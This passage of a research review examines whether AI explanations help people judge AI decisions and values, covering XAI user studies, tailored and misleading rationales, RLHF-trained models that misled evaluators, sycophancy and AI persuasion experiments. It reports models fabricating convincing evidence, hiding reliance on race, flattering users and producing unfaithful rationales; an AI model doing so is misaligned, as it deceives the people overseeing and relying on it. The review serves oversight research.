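A separate network made the diagnoses, and the language model GPT-4V wrote explanations to fit them. In one case the network mistook a harmless mole for a melanoma, and GPT-4V explained the diagnosis by noting that the two halves of the mole didn't match. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4V rarely invented features in its explanations but often cited ambiguous ones. A lay reader may see that a mole is lopsided without knowing how lopsided it has to be to cause concern.

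The 153 physicians had the harder task of naming the disease from a photograph. Wrong AI predictions had almost no effect on their accuracy. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe reports the lead author's view that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so bad advice could hardly make them less accurate. The lay people started at 69.7%, so their accuracy could drop much more. Medical students did seem more deferential than physicians on the same task, but the researchers counted people as deferential if they got every case wrong when the AI was wrong. That would include a student who ignored the AI but didn't know the disease.

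Physicians' accuracy improved most with the prediction alone and least with the language model's explanation. The 8.1-point difference was not significant, so it doesn't establish that explanations hinder experts. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports a modest benefit for specialists. The balanced accuracy of its 76 dermatologists was 79.9% with AI support alone and 82.7% with explanations added. However, 20 of them did worse with explanations, while 34 did better.

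### When the explanation is wrong

An explanation can be wrong even when the advice is right. Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023) studied this with bird identification in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*. The materials in their *Imperfect Natural Language Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* include a correctly identified cerulean warbler with an incorrect description, and a bird wrongly identified as an American goldfinch with a correct one. A description counts as correct here if it is consistent with the photograph, whether or not it reflects how the AI identified the bird.

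According to a summary in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), incorrect explanations made people less accurate, particularly non-experts. *Imperfections of XAI* (Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports effects on reliance and on the joint performance of people and AI among 136 participants. Everyone could compare the description with the bird, but novices also needed to know what to look for to avoid being misled.

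Baer and colleagues describe another experiment, on architectural styles, in which incorrect explanations also made people worse at the task when they later worked alone.

Baer and colleagues' own experiment is more relevant to faithfulness, because they asked 200 people to predict how a system would classify graphs. Participants saw graphs with a highlighted region that supposedly showed which part the system had used. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, they predicted the system's classification of 20 more graphs. The highlighting had a 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% overlap with the region that actually determined the classification, depending on the participant's group.

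Participants made worse predictions when the highlighting was 70% or 55% correct than when it was 100% correct, with no further drop between 70% and 55%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. So an explanation may not need to be perfectly faithful to be useful, but its faults matter beyond some point. Even with perfectly correct highlighting, only some participants predicted well above chance.

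People's ratings of how well they understood the system tracked their accuracy only when the highlighting was fully correct. An evaluator who is shown a partly unfaithful rationale therefore can't rely on her own sense of having understood the system.

### Feeling informed and relying too much

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues reported in *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026) that transparency can increase over-reliance on AI. They asked 200 people to judge, with advice from an AI, whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000. The advice was right only half the time. About half of the participants also saw how features of the car had contributed to the AI's estimate.

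People who found the AI more transparent switched from correct answers to its wrong ones more often. They also thought it was more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both views were associated with more of these errors. Among people with similar views on competence and responsibility, however, those who found the AI more transparent made fewer of these errors. The researchers conclude that transparency helps people scrutinise advice but also encourages them to defer to it, and that the second effect was stronger.

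However, Matschak and colleagues randomly assigned who received explanations, not how transparent the AI felt to them. The correlation between receiving an explanation and switching to a wrong answer was only 0.105, which for 200 people gives a p-value of about .14. Someone who generally trusts computers might call the AI transparent and follow its advice whether or not it explains itself. The study is good evidence that feeling informed is associated with over-reliance, but it doesn't show that the explanations caused the over-reliance.

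An explanation's content may matter more than how transparent it feels. Mehrotra, Centeio Jorge and colleagues (2024), in *Integrity-based Explanations for Fostering Appropriate Trust in AI Agents*, had 160 people estimate the calories in meals with an AI agent. Its explanations stressed honesty, transparency about its decision process, or fairness, which included candour about possible bias. The fairness explanations led to appropriate trust more often than the other two, but the honesty explanations produced higher subjective trust, so the version people trusted most would have been the wrong choice. A warning about bias may help because people then know where to look for mistakes.

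### When readers can check the claims

Explanations helped most when readers could easily check them. In the robot study, participants only had to compare prices, and the program guaranteed that the figures were right. In the smaller study of logic problems, participants could compare the argument with the passage. Lay people judging skin lesions had the image but lacked the knowledge to check the explanation against it.

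This pattern comes from comparing experiments that also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems. None of them varied how easily people could check the same explanation, so checkability is a well-supported guess about the cause, but not an established one. The null result with reasoning summaries suggests checkability isn't enough on its own.

An experiment with a less clear-cut task had a similar result. Evaluators screened entries to a social impact challenge run through MIT Solve, and a claim that a project is promising is much harder to check than a sum or a step in an argument. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* reports that AI recommendations alone improved the quality of the evaluators' decisions. Adding a narrative explanation made evaluators follow the advice more often and challenge it less when it was wrong, without improving the outcome.

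### From right answers to values

Value judgements have no known right answer, but they involve claims that an evaluator can check. When the triage software justifies treating A first, a medic can assess whether A would have died and how long B could wait. She is the authority on whether saving A was worth B's pain, because that depends on her own values.

She has no such authority over whether the justification is faithful. The robot study was designed to avoid this problem. Its participants also judged one route at a time and never had to predict what the robot would do next.

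That study's success therefore applies best to judging individual decisions. A rationale that sets out the alternatives and their drawbacks can help a medic decide whether she would have made the same choice, even if another program wrote it afterwards. To judge the software's values, she also needs evidence that the rationale reflects the software's actual reasons.

Checkable claims could even mislead her about the rest of the rationale. If she confirms that A was dying and agrees that saving A was worth B's pain, she may believe the software shares her priorities when it picked A for some other reason. This risk is greater if a system tailors its rationale to the reader.

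A medic's authority over her own values also has limits. The participants in the robot study had fixed prices, so an explanation couldn't change the right answer. But a medic who has never considered how much pain for a comrade would outweigh a small reduction in a stranger's risk of death might adopt the software's trade-off because it is the first one she sees. Some of the people who read a chatbot's account of their values similarly revised their own answers.

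Matschak and colleagues recommend that people record their own judgement before they see an AI's explanation. For value judgements, a medic could write down her choice and the trade-off she would accept, then compare both with the software's. The evidence that this order helps is mixed. In the skin lesion study, showing the AI's advice first tended to increase the share of deferential participants, but the increase among lay people was not significant, and final accuracy was about the same in either order.

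## Experiments with rationales written to persuade

In most of the experiments with known answers, the explanations were honest attempts to inform, even when they didn't help. But a designer can write explanations to win approval, and training can lead a system to produce explanations that people approve of, even if nobody intended that.

### Empty and misleading reasons

A reason can persuade people even when it contains no information. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (1978), Langer, Blank and Chanowitz had a stranger ask people at a photocopier for permission to go first. When the favour was small, 60% agreed to the bare request. Adding "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing, raised this to 93%, about the same as a real reason (94%). When the favour was large, 24% agreed whether they heard the empty reason or none at all, and 42% agreed when they heard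 a real one. People seem to have paid attention to what the reason said only when the favour was large.

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested the same idea with software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. Their 30 participants used a nutrition recommender that gave no explanations, empty ones or real ones. Empty and real explanations led to similar trust, but with about ten people per group, a difference could easily have gone undetected.

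Explanations like these can also backfire. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether songs had won or lost at the Eurovision Song Contest. Some participants saw "bogus" explanations, which sounded plausible but had little to do with how the AI made its predictions. They were less likely to follow the AI than participants who saw no explanation. Participants tended to stick with their own intuitions, and a bad reason may have given them something to disagree with.

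Unlike an empty explanation, a misleading one can hide the feature a reader would object to. In *How Do I Fool You?* (2020), Lakkaraju and Bastani studied a bail decision model that relied on race and gender. They built explanations that closely reproduced the model's decisions but mentioned only features people found acceptable, such as some that correlate with race. People with legal knowledge were more willing to trust the model after reading these explanations.

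Exposing such an explanation would require a cue test that varies only the defendant's race. Checking it against the model's ordinary decisions would not work, because the explanation predicts most of them correctly.

### Explanations matched to the reader

Lakkaraju and Bastani's explanations hid what people in general would reject. A designer who knows what a particular reader cares about can instead show her that. Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026), in *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?*, tested this with 167 people and three prediction tasks: whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and whether someone would want another date.

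Participants first made decisions without the AI, and the researchers estimated each person's decision criteria from the answers, much as the medic tries to work out w from the software's choices. Then, in each of 50 cases, participants made an initial decision, saw the AI's prediction and an explanation, and made a final decision.

The AI's predictions were always the original ones. Yang and colleagues changed only the criteria that the explanation highlighted, using the formula

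shown criteria = α × user's criteria + (1 − α) × AI's criteria.

The experiment used five values of α (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1), with ten cases at each. At 0, the explanation showed the AI's own criteria, and at 1 it showed the participant's criteria as if they were the AI's.

Suppose the triage software has w = 0.6 and the medic has w = 0.9. With α = 0.75, her screen would show 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.825. She would predict that the software will treat casualty C before casualty D, since that requires a weight above 0.75, but it will treat D first. For software with w = 0.1, the screen would show 0.70, so a real difference of 0.5 between the two systems would look like a difference of 0.125. The formula multiplies every difference between systems by 1 − α. At α = 1, the screen shows the medic her own weight for every system, so if she knows how the designers produced the display, it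 can't change her estimate of whether a system is aligned.

Participants did not know this. In the income task, they agreed with the AI significantly more often once α reached 0.75. The same happened in the dating task, where agreement had already increased at 0.25. In the reoffending task, agreement did not change significantly, but trust and satisfaction rose, most notably at 0.75 and above. Checking only whether the explanations changed decisions about defendants would have missed the rise in trust and satisfaction.

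The AI gave the same predictions at every level of α, so better advice can't explain the extra agreement. Each participant also saw all five levels, so the result doesn't depend on comparing trusting people with suspicious ones.

The finding is partly encouraging because people responded to whether the displayed criteria matched their own, as evaluators should when a rationale is faithful. Park and colleagues had found no detectable benefit from aligned reasons when the decision stayed the same, so it was unclear whether people used such information at all. But the same habit makes evaluators easy to fool with rationales tailored to them.

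Yang and colleagues also found that matching the explanations to participants made them more uniformly susceptible. Having several people review a decision could therefore offer less protection. If a system tailors its rationale to each reviewer, it may persuade the sceptics along with everyone else, each for a different reason.

However, the criteria in these tasks were mostly beliefs about what predicts an outcome, such as that education predicts income, rather than values. Yang and colleagues measured trust and satisfaction but not perceived value alignment. People would probably respond at least as strongly to a display of their own values, but this is a guess.

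After the main phase, the researchers told participants about the adjustment and asked what they thought of it. For the reoffending task, 71.8% objected to it, 95.2% thought disclosure was necessary and 64.7% thought it should be mandatory. Participants accepted the practice more readily in the dating task but still expected disclosure.

How much disclosure helps depends on what the designers disclose. If the medic knows that α is 0.75 and that the designers think her weight is 0.9, she can calculate the software's true weight, w, from the displayed 0.825: (0.825 − 0.75 × 0.9)/0.25 = 0.6. A notice that "explanations are personalised" would give her reason to be careful, but not enough information to calculate w. At α = 1 she could not recover w even with full disclosure, because the displayed weight would not depend on it.

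Some researchers deliberately bias explanations for the user's benefit. Fukuchi and Yamada (2024), in *Should XAI Nudge Human Decisions with Explanation Biasing?*, review their own trials of a system that predicts how an explanation will influence a user, then chooses what to show or emphasise to guide her towards the AI's suggestion without coercion. This could be reasonable when the AI is known to give better answers than the user, but not when she is judging its value alignment, because the method assumes the answer to her question, which is whether the AI's suggestions deserve her agreement.

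### Training on human approval

A system can produce persuasive rationales even if nobody planned for it to. Many language models are trained with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Developers collect people's ratings of a model's answers, train a second model (the *reward model*) to predict those ratings, and then train the first model to get high predicted ratings. If people sometimes approve of answers that only look right, this training can reward the model for producing them.

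*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, a model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements.

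The researchers trained two versions of the reading model, one with a reward model built for the task and one with a general reward model built from people's preferences between chatbots. For programming, they had seen that evaluators mostly wrote a couple of simple tests, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests. They then compared evaluators' judgements of each model before and after the training:

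| | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted | All judgements that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

After training, the models' answers were hardly more correct, but people approved of them more. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance. The trained models fabricated more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test that an evaluator wrote.

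Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later inspected the code and reported serious problems in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The reward model for the reading task never saw the passage, so it could not tell which answer was correct. The model being trained saw only the start of each passage, which in about 86 to 88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. Training could therefore hardly teach it to answer correctly, only to sound convincing. In the programming task, about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short.

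Chandna and colleagues reran the reading task with the general reward model and supplied the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the conflict between reward and accuracy disappeared. They had also switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. When they kept those changes but removed the passages, accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall as the reward rose. So the missing text explains why the model failed to learn the task, but the original result also seems to have depended on the older model or how it was prompted. They did not repeat the experiment with human evaluators or rerun the other settings.

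One of Wen and colleagues' findings still seems to hold. People accepted more wrong answers from the trained models, whatever was odd about the training. Whether ordinary RLHF has an effect of this size is now in serious doubt. Chandna and colleagues consider the underlying risk plausible and accept that optimising for users' feedback has led to misleading behaviour in real products.

People's ratings of rationales have much the same flaw as the reading experiment, where the reward model never sees the passage and can only score arguments on whether they sound right. Someone who rates the triage software's rationale can see the casualties, the decision and the stated reason, but not what produced the decision, so she can reward a sensible reason without being able to tell whether it is faithful. Developers can fix the reading task by supplying the passage, but for rationales they would have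 to supply the results of faithfulness tests.

*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that Sharma and colleagues found human raters more likely to prefer responses that matched a user's beliefs, and that training on these preferences sometimes made models agree with users at the expense of truth. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model excessively flattering. A model with this tendency might tailor its rationales much as Yang and colleagues did, even if nobody had written a formula for doing so.

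### How persuasive the text can be

Experiments on persuasion give some idea of how large these effects could be. They measure whether people change their beliefs or behaviour, and sometimes what they think of the persuader. None of the experiments below measured perceived value alignment.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran four experiments with 6,923 people for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). In the first, participants rated a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. Elite competitive debaters, who had prepared for hours and could win bonuses, shifted opinions by 8.3 points compared with a chat on a neutral topic. The AI shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to professional fundraisers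 raised the average donation by about 7p, and talking to the AI raised it by about 21p.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it wrote, which was 294 words per reply compared with the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited its replies to human length and speed, it no longer beat debaters who had received extra coaching. A word limit on rationales might therefore help, although the limited AI was still as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world.

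Accuracy mattered much less. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with how far people felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. This matters for any proposal that relies on evaluators to notice false rationales, because a false claim about why a system made a decision should be even harder to spot than these false claims about public facts.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered again, and its effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. But a medic who approves the software on the day she reads its rationale would decide before the effect had time to fade.

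Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested more directly whether truth helps persuasion. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a language model that argued either for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false. With a version of GPT-4o that had its safeguards removed, belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. With the standard version, belief rose by 11.9 points and fell by 12.9. The rise and fall did not differ significantly in size for either version, though arguments against the theories produced more very large changes.

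In the first experiment, participants also rated the model that misled them as more collaborative (0.83 against 0.41 on a scale from −2 to 2) and its arguments as stronger (4.11 against 3.84 out of 5). The collaboration rating is probably the closest these persuasion experiments come to measuring whether a model seems to share someone's aims. Costello and colleagues suggest that participants already found the theories partly credible, so a model that argued for the theories affirmed their judgement.

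When instructed to use only accurate and truthful arguments, the model raised belief in a conspiracy much less when arguing for it, by 4.6 points, but still lowered belief by 11.0 points when arguing against it. The increase was smaller partly because the model sometimes refused to promote the theory or argued against it. Without such an instruction, GPT-5.2 mostly would not promote conspiracies even when told to, while other newer models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4) mostly complied.

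A developer could usefully give the same instruction to a model that writes rationales. But it worked here because the model was largely accurate about which claims about the world were true. Language models are much less accurate about what drove their own decisions. The instruction also allowed the model to mislead people with true statements, which a rationale can easily do. The rationale "A had the graver injury" may be true and still omit that the software would have treated B if B had been an officer.

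### Approval without a change in behaviour

People can approve of an adviser without changing their behaviour. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked people how they would split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody.

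Participants rated the AI as much more convincing and trustworthy than the human advisers, by about 0.9 standard deviations on each. Yet average donations were £25.80 with AI advice, £28.30 with human advice and £30.40 with none, and the differences were not significant. (They are not evidence of exactly zero effect either, since the statistical support for "no difference" was weak to moderate.)

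This is compatible with the fundraising result because Hackenburg and colleagues instructed their AI to raise money, whereas Maier and colleagues told theirs only to give advice and stay on topic. When the advisers suggested an amount, the AI suggested £36.70 on average and the humans £35.90, so there was little reason for donations to differ.

The AI's suggestions are more worrying than the donations. When the researchers asked the model to make the donation decision itself, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts, including when they prompted it as an adviser. In conversations with people, it recommended donating less than half of that. It also affirmed what the person was planning in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. People who found their adviser more agreeable in this way also found it less manipulative.

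An evaluator who discusses a donation with this model would probably conclude that its priorities are close to hers. If she then let it allocate the money on its own, it might give everything away. The experiment didn't test delegation, but it suggests that a medic who wants to know what triage software will do should look at decisions it makes before it has any information about her views.

### What carries over to judging values

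Feedback usually protects people from a persuasive but unreliable adviser. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss questions about science, logic and probability with assistants that argued for either the right or the wrong answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a consistently right assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so participants had learned nothing useful from their experience with the wrong assistant.

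The medic gets no such feedback on triage decisions that depend on values. Her closest substitute is to predict the software's next choice from its stated priorities and check whether she was right.

People may also resist an argument less when it comes from a machine. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes studies in which every participant debated a language model, but some believed it was a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they thought it was pointless to try to persuade it. Evaluators who read a rationale on a screen can't argue with it, so this effect may matter more for systems that explain their decisions in conversation.

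These experiments suggest that people's approval of a rationale is poor evidence that it is true, particularly if someone wrote it, or trained a system to write it, to win that approval. But a 13-point change in people's opinion of a policy can't be used to estimate how much a rationale would change how far they think a system shares their values. Recognising one's own values in a system is different from revising a belief about a policy, and people may be harder or easier to persuade of it.

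The experiments also don't establish that persuasive rationales would make evaluators worse at telling aligned systems from misaligned ones, since the rationales might raise all ratings by a similar amount. However, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people who initially agreed little with the policy and 3.7 among those who agreed more, perhaps partly because the second group had less room to move. Misaligned systems also start with lower ratings. If persuasive rationales work in the same way, they would raise those ratings the most, narrowing the gap between the systems an evaluator should reject and those she should accept.
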